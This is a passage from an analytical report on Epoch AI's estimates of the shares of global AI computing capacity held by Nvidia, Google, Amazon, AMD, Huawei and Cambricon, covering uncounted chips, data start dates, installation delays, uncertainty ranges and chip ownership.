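| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | at most 154,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 528,000 |

Epoch mostly followed SemiAnalysis, which specializes in semiconductors and whose estimate is far more detailed. IDC's full-year count, published in 2026, was 812,000 Huawei chips. This supports Epoch's total but not its split between the 910B and the 910C, which affects the capacity estimate more. Bernstein's estimate has only 12.5% fewer chips than Epoch's but 27% less capacity, because it includes a smaller share of 910Cs, which are more than twice as fast as 910Bs.

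The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, which could be far fewer than Huawei's total. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so all the Ascends in Epoch's estimates for 2024 and 2025 would have used about 1.9 million dies. Huawei could therefore have made all of them with TSMC dies.

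The chips' speed is uncertain too. Published figures for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its 8-bit speed is twice as high. For the 910C, the published 16-bit figures are 780 to 800 trillion, but Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed, so it assumed that this chip is also about twice as fast at 8 bits. That makes a 910C equal to 0.77 H100s. The assumption seems reasonable, since TechNode describes the 910C as two 910Bs combined.

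If the 910C were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, it would count as 0.4 H100s, and Huawei's capacity for 2025 would fall to about 307,000 H100e. In a later report on Huawei, Epoch AI noted that the 910C does not natively support the FP8 format. It instead compared the 16-bit speeds of the 910C and the H100, which gives a ratio of about 0.8. This nearly matches the earlier ratio but does not confirm the 910C's 8-bit speed.

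Epoch's simulation gives Huawei about 180,000 H100e for 2024 (90% interval 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 for 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). The 2025 interval is probably too narrow, since it excludes the capacity that Bernstein's estimate implies. In the January table, Epoch calls the intervals for Huawei's chip counts "relatively unprincipled". Still, using the Commerce Department's number for Huawei in 2025 would raise Nvidia's share of the stock at the end of September only from 64.5% to about 65.6%.

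Huawei is unlikely to catch up much with Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascends, almost twice as many as in 2025, but their combined capacity would be only 880,000 H100e. Half of the chips are a version of the new Ascend 950, which has only about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e, about 26 times Huawei's total.

### Cambricon

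Cambricon, a Beijing company, competes with Huawei in China. Epoch added it after the January release, so the January table has no rows for it. The Siyuan 590 accounted for nearly all of Cambricon's AI chip revenue in 2024 and 2025.

Cambricon's annual report gives the total number of chips it sold, but this includes small "edge" chips for use outside data centers. Epoch AI subtracts those in four steps:

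1. Cambricon sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, an increase of 201.57%, so it sold about 38,943 in 2024.
2. It produced about 25,042 chips in 2024. Epoch treats these as the Siyuan 590s sold that year, which leaves 13,901 edge chips.
3. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 470 yuan each. At the same price, the 3.39 million yuan they brought in during 2025 equals about 7,204 chips.
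4. Subtracting 7,204 from 117,436 leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s sold in 2025.

The second step is questionable because the production figure covers all of Cambricon's products, so some of the 25,042 chips may have been edge chips. However, outside estimates also put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. The problem matters even less for 2025, since the count would rise by only 7% if Cambricon had sold no edge chips. IDC's figure of 116,000 for that year is also close to the count.

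Epoch uses a reported speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second for Cambricon's chips, which makes each one equal to 0.26 H100s. Cambricon's 2025 sales then equal about 29,000 H100e, and its sales for both years combined equal about 35,000. The combined figure is 0.2% of the 16.54 million H100e in the January table, so including Cambricon would lower Nvidia's share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

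A higher chip speed would not change Cambricon's share much. Some reports put the Siyuan 590's 16-bit speed at 345 trillion operations per second. If its 8-bit speed were twice that, Cambricon's total for the two years would be about 47,000 H100e, still only 0.3%.

Cambricon is growing quickly, and Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. The company depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which also makes chips for Huawei. Huawei's new factories could free up some of SMIC's capacity for Cambricon, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. At the Siyuan 590's speed, 500,000 chips would equal 130,000 H100e. The total could be higher, because Cambricon also plans to sell the more advanced Siyuan 690.

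### How much the missing chips could matter

Epoch AI thinks the AI chips it doesn't count probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. It describes its research on most of the companies that design these chips as limited and shallow. It also relies on supply chain data and on the argument that people would hear more about any other designer as large as AMD.

The bound matters because uncounted chips lower the share of every designer in the table:

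share of all chips = share of counted chips × (1 − fraction uncounted)

If the missing chips made up 10% of the total, Nvidia's share would be 0.645 × 0.9, or 58%, instead of 64.5%. "Over 60%" would be true only if they made up less than about 7%.

Later estimates put Nvidia's share slightly higher. The March cut to Amazon's figures raised it to about 67%, which would fall to just over 60% if a tenth of the world's capacity were missing from the count. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the share at over 66%, which would fall to about 59.5% on the same assumption. Whether Nvidia's share is above 60% therefore depends on whether the uncounted chips come close to the 10% limit.

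Some of the best evidence that the omitted chips don't add much computing capacity comes from the supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD use most of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's dataset on chip components. That leaves little for chips from other large American companies. The evidence is weaker for Groq, whose chips have their memory built in, and for Chinese designers, which can use domestic manufacturers and stockpiled memory.

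Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. It had only recently launched the MTIA 300, so Epoch thinks most of those chips are MTIA 100s and 200s, which are much slower than an H100. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips, but there is little public information about them.

Intel missed its $500 million sales target for its Gaudi chips in 2024. It then aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3s in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100. In mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory, so it probably fell short again.

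Groq told investors it expected $500 million in revenue in 2025. Nvidia has since absorbed much of the company, so Groq's future chips may count as Nvidia's. Cerebras, another startup, has a major deal with OpenAI, but little is publicly known about how many chips it has shipped. Epoch found no concrete sales figures for a third startup, SambaNova.

The largest group of uncounted chips may be those from Chinese companies other than Huawei and Cambricon. According to Khaleej Times, IDC estimated that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI cards in China in 2025. Subtracting Huawei's and Cambricon's cards leaves about 722,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, supplied 265,000 of these, Baidu's Kunlunxin supplied 116,000, and Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX together supplied about 200,000.

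Many of these cards are probably slow. IDC also counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards in China that year, while Epoch's January table lists only 533,000 H20s for the first nine months. Smuggling could explain part of the gap, but IDC probably also includes cheaper cards that Epoch leaves out. The research firm DIGITIMES uses a narrower category, "high-end" accelerators for the cloud. Its *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast Chinese shipments of 2.12 million in 2026, up 136%, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025.

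The rough calculation below shows how much these chips might add. The assumptions are generous for Intel and cover a wide range of chip speeds for the Chinese designers, from a Siyuan 590 to a 910C. The speed of Meta's chips is a guess.

| Chips | Assumption | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta MTIA | 500,000 chips at 0.2 H100e | 100,000 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 250,000 chips at 1 H100e | 250,000 |
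| Groq | $500 million at Nvidia's average of $16,600 per H100e | 30,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | 722,000 chips at 0.26–0.77 H100e | 188,000–556,000 |
| Total | | 568,000–936,000 |

Epoch estimates the capacity it counts at about 20 million H100e, so these chips would make up about 3% to 4.5% of the total. For the uncounted share to reach 7%, Microsoft, Cerebras and all the others would need roughly another 570,000 to 940,000 H100e. That is about half to three-quarters of what AMD had sold by the end of 2025, which seems unlikely given how little public evidence there is of large sales by these companies.

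Estimates of China's total capacity also suggest that the smaller Chinese designers have added little. China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, including chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That would be about 2 million H100e. Huawei, Cambricon, smuggled chips and the models Nvidia designed for China account for about 1.8 million of that on Epoch's central estimates. The remaining 200,000 is very uncertain, partly because Epoch's range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

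The 10% bound does not cover gaming GPUs and other consumer chips, which Epoch AI excludes because they are poorly suited to large AI workloads. Including them would probably raise Nvidia's share, since Nvidia is also the largest seller of gaming GPUs. The effect would probably be small, though, because close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data centers.

Other designers could supply a larger fraction of the chips sold in 2026. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to account for more than half of China's 2.12 million high-end accelerators that year, which leaves up to about 1 million for Cambricon and the uncounted Chinese companies. If each of those chips were as fast as a 910C, together they would add about 0.8 million H100e, or 3.5% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2026. OpenAI's first chip, which Broadcom is already supplying, would add to the uncounted total unless Epoch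 begins to track it.

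## When each series starts, and how the shares have moved since 2022

Adding up Epoch AI's January table quarter by quarter shows Nvidia's share of all AI computing capacity falling from 100% in early 2022 to 64.5% in September 2025. Most of that fall appears because Epoch's data on the other designers start later, not because Nvidia lost market share.

### Start dates

| Designer | First quarter in the January table | Days covered in that quarter |
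|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | January–March 2022 | 60 of 90 |
| Google | October–December 2022 | 62 of 92 |
| Amazon, AMD and Huawei | January–March 2024 | all |

The first quarters for Nvidia and Google are incomplete because the fiscal periods used for them began partway through those quarters, on 31 January 2022 for Nvidia and 31 October 2022 for Google's supplier, Broadcom. The series for Cambricon, which Epoch added later, starts in 2024.

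Epoch AI says in the database's FAQ that the Google series starts in 2023, but the table has three rows of TPUs for the last two months of 2022. Epoch AI probably means Broadcom's 2023 fiscal year, which includes those months.

Epoch AI starts the series at different dates mainly because more information is available for recent years. It also presumes that Amazon's volumes before 2024 were low, and thinks it likely that the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend chips are less than two years old. It starts Nvidia's series in 2022 because AI chips typically last three to six years and sales have grown fast, so older chips should be a small part of the stock.

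Epoch expects the previous two years of sales to make up a large majority of the stock at any time. Nvidia's series is long enough to test this. The last two years accounted for 91% of the capacity Nvidia sold from 2022 to September 2025. Leaving out old chips therefore distorts an estimate of today's stock only slightly, but it distorts a comparison of today's shares with those of 2022 or 2023 much more.

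### Nvidia's share in 2022 and 2023

Nvidia is the only designer in the table for the first nine months of 2022, so its share is automatically 100%, although other companies' chips were already on the market. Epoch's timeline dates Google's TPU v4i to early 2020 and the preview of the v4 to May 2022. AMD released its MI250X in November 2021, but the chip doesn't appear in the table until the first quarter of 2024, when AMD sold about 30,000.

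Google's first 62 days in the data contain about 13,800 H100e, a rate of 20,500 per quarter. If Google had bought TPUs at that rate throughout 2022, Nvidia would have supplied about 77% of the two companies' capacity that year, rather than the 95% shown in the table.

If Nvidia's share of the stock was really 77% at the start of 2023, it rose to about 83% during the year, because Nvidia supplied 85% of the capacity that the two companies added. The table instead shows its share falling from 95% to 87%.

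Market conditions also make a rise more plausible. Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI attributes this surge, led by Nvidia's new H100, to demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### The designers that start in 2024

Epoch AI does not correct its totals for the missing data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It argues that these designers accounted for less than 10% of total chip production as of the first quarter of 2024, and probably less in earlier years.

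The argument holds only if "production" means everything produced up to that date. The three designers had 9% of the stock at the end of March 2024, but that stock includes only one quarter of their sales and more than two years of Nvidia's. In that quarter, they supplied 25% of the capacity sold, 32% of the chips, and at least 15% of the total by cost (the table has no price for Amazon's older chips).

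The 25% is probably too high, because it includes Trainium2 chips that the January table lists months before their launch. Removing those chips and using Epoch's revised range for Amazon's older ones lowers the figure to between 14% and 18%, still well above 10%.

Nobody knows how much capacity these companies supplied in 2022 and 2023. The table below shows how Nvidia's share of the stock would change if they had supplied 10% or 25% of the world's new capacity in those two years.

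| Share of 2022–2023 capacity missing from the data | Nvidia's share, end of 2023 | Nvidia's share, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 64.5% |
| 10% | 78% | 63.8% |
| 25% | 65% | 62.5% |

The figure for 2023 could be wrong by more than 20 percentage points, while the one for 2025 changes by at most two. In the last row, Nvidia's share hardly falls over the 21 months. That case is extreme, since Epoch is probably right that the three companies were smaller before 2024, but it shows that the 87% is an unreliable measure of Nvidia's position at the time.

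Chips from before 2022 matter even less for the 2025 figure. In an earlier series on Nvidia alone, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 per year since 2019. At that rate, the 269,000 H100e that Nvidia sold in 2022 would imply a stock of roughly 207,000 H100e from before that year. Including those older chips would raise Nvidia's share in September 2025 from 64.5% to 64.9%, before counting any other company's old chips.

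The missing data may also have inflated Epoch's January estimate that capacity was growing 3.3 times per year, because recorded quarterly sales jump when the table starts to include three more designers. Epoch expected the effect to be minimal. If the three companies had supplied 25% of sales all along, the growth rate would have been about 2.9 times per year, still within Epoch's 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

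### An earlier estimate with only two designers

Before building the sales database, Epoch AI published an estimate of who owned AI chips in mid-2024. It counted only Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs because it assumed these made up a very large majority of AI hardware. Amazon had said it would offer clusters of up to 100,000 Trainium chips, but Epoch saw no public evidence that Amazon, Meta or Microsoft had deployed their own chips on a large scale.

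Epoch estimated that Nvidia sold roughly 3 million H100e from the start of 2022 to mid-2024. For Google, it relied on two research firms, and a report from one of them, SemiAnalysis, implied about 650,000 H100e by September 2024. Nvidia would have 82% of the combined total of those two figures. In the January table, Nvidia has 72% of the stock at the end of June 2024, or 76% to 78% with the revised Amazon figures.

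The assumption about Amazon was reasonable. On the revised figures, Amazon had supplied no more than 3% of the stock by then.

The estimate was further off for AMD. Epoch left AMD out partly because AMD's quarterly AI chip revenue had reached only about 4% of Nvidia's. But AMD charged much less per unit of computing capacity. In the January table, the capacity AMD sold in the second quarter of 2024 equals 17% of Nvidia's.

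### Shares of the stock

| End of | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | Huawei | Total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 95.1% | 4.9% | no data | no data | no data | 0.28 |
| 2023 | 86.9% | 13.1% | no data | no data | no data | 1.57 |
| March 2024 | 77.6% | 13.1% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.50 |
| 2024 | 68.2% | 13.6% | 7.7% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 6.88 |
| September 2025 | 64.5% | 16.9% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 3.5% | 16.54 |

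These are sums from the version of 28 January 2026, before the cut to Amazon's figures.

Nvidia's share falls by more than nine points in the first three months of 2024, when the three late series begin. It keeps falling for the rest of the year because the stock includes two years of capacity from only Nvidia and Google, and each new quarter of sales from all five designers makes that older capacity a smaller part of the total.

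When Epoch AI calculated how much of the world's capacity the largest cloud companies own, it started the trend in 2024, because its TPU data start in 2023 and totals based on less than a year of past data are unstable. Requiring a year of past data for all five designers would start their comparison at the end of 2024. From then until September 2025, Nvidia's share fell only from 68.2% to 64.5%.

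### Shares of quarterly sales

Quarterly sales show more clearly how the market has changed, because each quarter from early 2024 onward covers the same five designers and excludes chips sold earlier.

| Quarter | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | Huawei | Total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 62% | 13% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 0.92 |
| April–June 2024 | 61% | 13% | 12% | 11% | 4% | 1.12 |
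| July–September 2024 | 61% | 13% | 10% | 12% | 3% | 1.36 |
| October–December 2024 | 65% | 15% | 7% | 11% | 2% | 1.90 |
| January–March 2025 | 63% | 16% | 11% | 6% | 5% | 2.72 |
| April–June 2025 | 62% | 21% | 9% | 3% | 4% | 3.05 |
| July–September 2025 | 61% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3.89 |

Nvidia's share of sales was almost the same at the end of this period as at the beginning. A constant share of sales is enough to explain the whole fall in its share of the stock since 2023. If Nvidia had sold 61.8% of the capacity in every quarter, as it did in the first, its share of the stock would have dropped from 87% to 64.2% by September 2025, close to the actual 64.5%.

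Small movements between quarters mean little. For example, Nvidia's share peaks at 65% in late 2024, the quarter in which the table lists its first B200s. If half of those chips arrived in the next quarter, Nvidia's shares for the two quarters would be 60% and 66% instead of 65% and 63%.

If Nvidia's share of sales stays at about 62%, its share of the stock will gradually approach 62%. Its share of the stock will also respond more slowly to changes in sales than it did in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up 60% of the stock. At the sixfold growth of 2023, they would make up 83%.

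### Google's gains

Google's share of the capacity sold rose from 13% in early 2024 to about 20% in the middle of 2025. Since Nvidia's share stayed level, other designers' shares must have fallen, and AMD accounted for most of the loss. Its share fell from 10% in 2024 to 5% in the first nine months of 2025.

Comparing Nvidia with Google alone avoids the distortion from adding designers whose data start in 2024. Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined computing capacity fell from 87% at the end of 2023 to 83% a year later and 79% in September 2025. Its share of their quarterly sales fell from 82% in early 2024 to 75%. Google, Nvidia's largest rival, has grown faster than Nvidia, even though Nvidia's share of the whole market has held steady.

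Google's share of capacity grew because it switched from the v5e to the v6e, which provides much more computing capacity per dollar. The size of the increase therefore depends on when Epoch assumes the switch took place. Google's share of chips sold, measured by cost, fell slightly, from 8% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the third quarter of 2025.

Still, the increase is probably real. Even if the TPU counts for the third quarter of 2025 were at the bottom of Epoch's 90% intervals, Google's share of sales would be about 16%, higher than in any quarter before 2025.

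### What the Amazon revision changes

In March 2026, Epoch cut its Trainium2 estimate, which raises the other designers' shares. The table below uses Epoch's revised timeline for Amazon and the January figures for everything else. It assumes that half of the Trainium2 chips for the second half of 2025 had arrived by the end of September. The ranges come from Epoch's uncertainty about Amazon's older chips.

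| | January table | With the revised Amazon figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, share of stock at end of 2024 | 68% | 70–71% |
| Nvidia, share of stock in September 2025 | 64.5% | about 67% |
| Nvidia, share of 2024 sales | 63% | 64–66% |
| Nvidia, share of January–September 2025 sales | 62% | 65% |
| Google, share of 2024 sales | 14% | 14–15% |
| Google, share of January–September 2025 sales | 19% | 20% |

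Nvidia's level is two or three points higher, but the trend is the same. Its share of sales was about as large in 2025 as in 2024, and Google's grew by around six points.

The revision makes the individual quarters of 2024 less certain. If all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for that year arrived in the last quarter, Nvidia's share of sales would have fallen from between 68% and 71% in the first quarter to 61% or 62% in the last, then recovered in 2025. The annual figures are safer to compare because they do not depend on when in the year Amazon received its chips.

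### The end of 2025

The January table's rows for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete, so they can't be used to calculate shares of sales. Doing so would give Nvidia 47% of the quarter's sales and Amazon 25%, making it look as if Nvidia's share had fallen sharply in three months.

Voronoi's chart gives complete figures for the quarter, with Nvidia at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of sales, and Google at 976,000, or about 22%. AMD and Amazon each had about 5%, and Huawei had 3%. Nvidia's share of the quarter's sales is close to its share of the total stock of computing capacity, so the two are easy to confuse.

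Adding Voronoi's figures to the January table, with the revised total for Amazon, gives the shares at the end of the year:

| Designer | Share of 2025 sales | Stock at end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65% | 13.6 | about 67% |
| Google | 21% | 3.8 | 18–19% |
| AMD | 5% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Amazon | 5% | 1.0–1.1 | 5–6% |
| Huawei | 4% | 0.7 | 3–4% |

This calculation combines two versions of the data, but its totals agree with Epoch AI's own estimates. Epoch AI puts the total stock at about 20 million H100e, and this calculation gives 20.3 million to 20.5 million. Epoch AI also estimated that the stock tripled in 2025 and that the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. The sums above give 3.0 to 3.1 times for the stock and about 2.7 times for added capacity.

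### The shares in 2026

Epoch AI last updated its sales database on 24 November 2026. Two results it published that month can be used to estimate Nvidia's share of total computing capacity in mid-2026. Li found that the total 8-bit capacity of all chips sold grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of it by the end of that period.

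With the revised Amazon figures, the stock was about 12.2 million H100e in June 2025, so it reached roughly 31.6 million a year later. Blackwell chips made up half of that, or 15.8 million. The older chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 add about 5 million H100e, or 16%. Nvidia's share of the stock in mid-2026 was therefore about 66%, or slightly more if it sold many Hoppers in 2026.

The same figures imply that designers sold about 11.2 million H100e in the first half of 2026. Blackwell chips made up about 7.2 million of that, or 64%, though rounding in the published figures could move this share by two or three percentage points either way. Nvidia's share of sales seems to have stayed close to its 2025 level of 65%.

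Google's position changed more from quarter to quarter. Epoch estimates that TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, which implies about 1 million in the second. Nvidia's reported revenue gives a rough estimate of its sales for the same quarters, assuming that compute stayed at 80% of data center revenue after the quarter ending in April and that buyers paid about $17,000 per H100e, as they did for the B300 in 2025.

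| Quarter | Nvidia (million H100e) | TPUs (million H100e) | Nvidia's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 75% |
| October–December 2025 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 75% |
| April–June 2026 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 80% |
| July–September 2026 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 70% |

Google's share seems to have fallen in the spring, when it was switching to the expensive TPU v7. Epoch's figures imply shipments of about 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter of 2026, down from 781,000 in the third quarter of 2025. Google then more than made up the loss over the summer.

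The figure for Nvidia in the last row may be too low, because Epoch AI counts revenue from the new Rubin chips as if it came from B300s. If Rubin offers more capacity per dollar than the B300, Nvidia sold more than 4.7 million H100e.

If the remaining designers supplied 14% of the capacity sold in the third quarter of 2026, as they did in 2025, Nvidia supplied about 60% and Google about 26%. Even so, Nvidia's share of the total stock of computing capacity would have fallen only from about 66% to 65%.

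Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said TPU shipments to Google and Anthropic were still increasing in the autumn. This growth could raise Google's share further.

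## What the shares say about capacity in use

Epoch AI counts chips that designers have sold or delivered, including those not yet running in a server. Designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. This delay affects the shares less than the total, because the shares change much only if some designers' chips take longer to install than others'.

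### From delivery to operation

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its direct customer, often a company that assembles servers. That company still has to build the servers and ship them to the final buyer, which can take weeks or months to install them. Epoch AI does not adjust its figures for any of these steps.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, reported in May 2025 that installing them took about three months. By the end of the year, it was installing chips within weeks of getting access to a finished data center. Epoch AI models CoreWeave's delay as one quarter in early 2025 and about five weeks by the last quarter. A long delay would also be expensive, since the chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 each and storing a quarter's supply would tie up billions of dollars.

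The evidence for other designers comes from different stages between a chip's production and its use. The TPU count is based on Broadcom's revenue, so it includes chips that Google may not have installed yet. Amazon's 1.4 million "landed" Trainium2 chips may already have been running. For AMD, You and colleagues warn that customers may switch chips on in a later quarter than AMD books the sale. For Huawei, Epoch assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the company sold every chip it made.

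The table below shows how different delays would change Nvidia's share of operating capacity at the end of September 2025. The figures are sums from the January table, with and without the later cut to Amazon's numbers.

| Delay between sale and operation | Nvidia's share, January table | Nvidia's share, revised Amazon figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | about 67% |
| One quarter for every designer | 65.5% | about 68% |
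| Two quarters for every designer | 66.6% | about 69% |
| One and a half quarters for Nvidia, one for the others | 62.7% | about 65% |
| One quarter for Nvidia, none for the others | 58.5% | about 61% |
| None for Nvidia, one quarter for the others | 71.0% | about 73% |

If all designers' chips take equally long to go from sale to operation, Nvidia's share of operating capacity is slightly higher than its share of capacity sold, because the chips running in September are those sold by June or March, when its share of the stock was higher. A longer delay for Nvidia lowers its share, and its delay probably is longer, because many of its chips go to server makers after Epoch has counted them. But an extra quarter seems too long, given how quickly CoreWeave was installing chips by late 2025. The two effects partly cancel, so Nvidia's share of operating capacity was probably within two or three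 percentage points of its share of capacity sold.

The count also leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not sold. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported that it included about 700,000 H200s, probably intended for China. Selling all of them would have raised Nvidia's share of the counted capacity by only about one percentage point.

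### Retired chips

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, and it considers the effect negligible because sales are growing much faster than chips wear out. The January table supports this. If every chip lasted exactly three years, the low end of the range Epoch AI considers likely, only chips sold before October 2022 would have been retired by the end of September 2025. The table lists 192,000 H100e of these chips, all Nvidia's, and removing them lowers Nvidia's share from 64.5% to 64.0%.

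A harsher test is to remove every chip sold before 2024. That takes away 1.57 million H100e, of which 1.36 million came from Nvidia:

(10.66 − 1.36) ÷ (16.54 − 1.57) = 62%

Google's share rises from 16.9% to 17.3%. With the revised Amazon figures, Nvidia's share falls from about 67% to about 65%.

Actual retirements were probably much smaller. Epoch AI thinks many chips from 2023 and earlier are still in service, and it assumes that CoreWeave will retire none in 2026 because demand for older chips remains strong.

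### How uncertain the shares are

The January table has a 90% interval for each chip in each quarter, except for Amazon's chips, but it has no interval for any designer's share. A rough outer bound comes from setting one designer's chips at the bottom of their intervals and another's at the top. These are the totals for July to September 2025, in millions of H100e:

| Designer | Low | Central | High |
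|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.02 | 2.37 | 2.79 |
| Google | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Amazon, AMD and Huawei | | 0.72 | |

With Nvidia low and Google high, Nvidia's share of the quarter's sales is 53%:

2.02 ÷ (2.02 + 1.04 + 0.72) = 53%

With Nvidia high and Google low, it is 68%:

2.79 ÷ (2.79 + 0.58 + 0.72) = 68%

The two extremes are unlikely to occur together. Each company's true total has a 5% chance of being below its 90% interval and a 5% chance of being above it. If the errors for Nvidia and Google are unrelated, the chance that Nvidia's total is below its interval while Google's is above is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400.

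Even that probably overstates the risk, because Nvidia's low total is calculated as if Epoch had overestimated every Nvidia chip at once. Some of those errors should offset each other. Nvidia's revenue is known, so if Epoch assigns too much of it to the B200, it assigns too little to other chips.

Other errors affect several estimates in the same direction. If Epoch overestimates both Nvidia's and Google's sales by 10%, Nvidia's share hardly changes, because the ratio between the two stays the same. But an error that affects only Nvidia, such as a price that is too high in every quarter, does not average out when the quarters are added up, so the stock can be almost as uncertain as a single quarter's sales.

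The next table compares the outer bounds with a rough 90% range for Nvidia's share. The rough range assumes that the errors for Nvidia and Google are independent, but that each company's own errors all go in the same direction. Both calculations use central estimates for the other designers. The revised figures for the quarter use Epoch AI's current estimate of 290,000 Trainium2 chips instead of 575,000.

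| Nvidia's share | Central | Outer bounds | Rough 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter sales, January table | 61% | 53–68% | 56–66% |
| Third-quarter sales, revised Amazon figures | 64% | 56–72% | 59–70% |
| Stock in September 2025, January table | 64.5% | 57–71% | 59–69% |
| Stock in September 2025, revised Amazon figures | about 67% | 59–74% | 62–72% |

By the same calculation, the chance that Nvidia had supplied over 60% of the counted stock is a little above 90% using the January figures and about 98% using the revised ones. For the third quarter's sales alone, the chance falls to about 60% using the January figures and 90% using the revised ones.

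These probabilities are too confident if Epoch's intervals are too narrow, and there is evidence that they are. Nvidia's own total for Blackwell chips was above the top of Epoch's intervals, and the January revision to the TPU model was larger than expected from the intervals. The Blackwell discrepancy, at least, points to a higher share for Nvidia than Epoch estimated. The probabilities also leave out designers that Epoch doesn't count.

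### Who owns the chips and who depends on them

Google was the largest owner of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI. The chips it designed made up 18% to 19% of the total. TPUs supplied roughly three-quarters of Google's own capacity, and Nvidia chips supplied most of the rest.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 60% of the capacity Nvidia has sold. The AI developer xAI owns at least 3%, and CoreWeave is probably the largest owner after those five. Smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and other buyers own roughly a quarter.

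Ownership has become more concentrated even though Nvidia's share of sales has hardly changed. The five largest owners held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Nvidia's share of the stock understates its share of the capacity sold to other companies. Through 2025, Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed, so other companies could not buy TPUs or Trainiums. By September 2025, Nvidia had supplied 87% of the capacity from the three designers in the January table that sold chips to others. Without Huawei, which sells almost entirely in China, the figure is 91%. Companies that rent computing had more choice, because Google and Amazon rent out their chips. Buyers have also had more choice since Google began selling TPUs in 2026.

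Nvidia's power to set prices also depends on how concentrated its customers are, so even a 91% share does not measure that power. Its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest cloud companies pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller ones do. Epoch AI interprets Nvidia's investments in smaller cloud companies as an effort to keep a few large buyers from dominating the market.

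The chips a company owns show more clearly how much it depends on Nvidia. Google gets about a quarter of its capacity from Nvidia, while Microsoft and Meta get most of theirs from it. Amazon is in between. Epoch attributes 8% to 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Amazon, which suggests that Amazon owns 1.1 million to 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips supply about 1.0 million to 1.1 million H100e.

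Even Google has needed Nvidia's chips. In 2024, it reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s, worth about $15 billion. One industry analyst said Google would rather install TPUs but could not get enough to fill its data centers.

The world shares are particularly misleading for China. Huawei supplied only 3% to 4% of the world's capacity, but its 0.7 million H100e make up nearly two-thirds of the capacity Chinese companies have bought through official channels. Nvidia supplied most of the rest. Counting smuggled Nvidia chips would lower Huawei's share in China, possibly to below half.

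Ownership also differs from use. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of its own Gemini models. Epoch AI therefore guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, uses slightly less than half of Google's total. OpenAI owned little of the roughly 1.7 million H100e it used at the end of 2025.

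Anthropic rents Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia chips, so it depends less on any one designer than its lack of owned chips might suggest. The data described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* indicate each developer's capacity better than the sales or ownership data do.

A company that uses chips from several designers is still exposed to problems further up the supply chain, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC and the same few memory suppliers.

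### Checks by other methods

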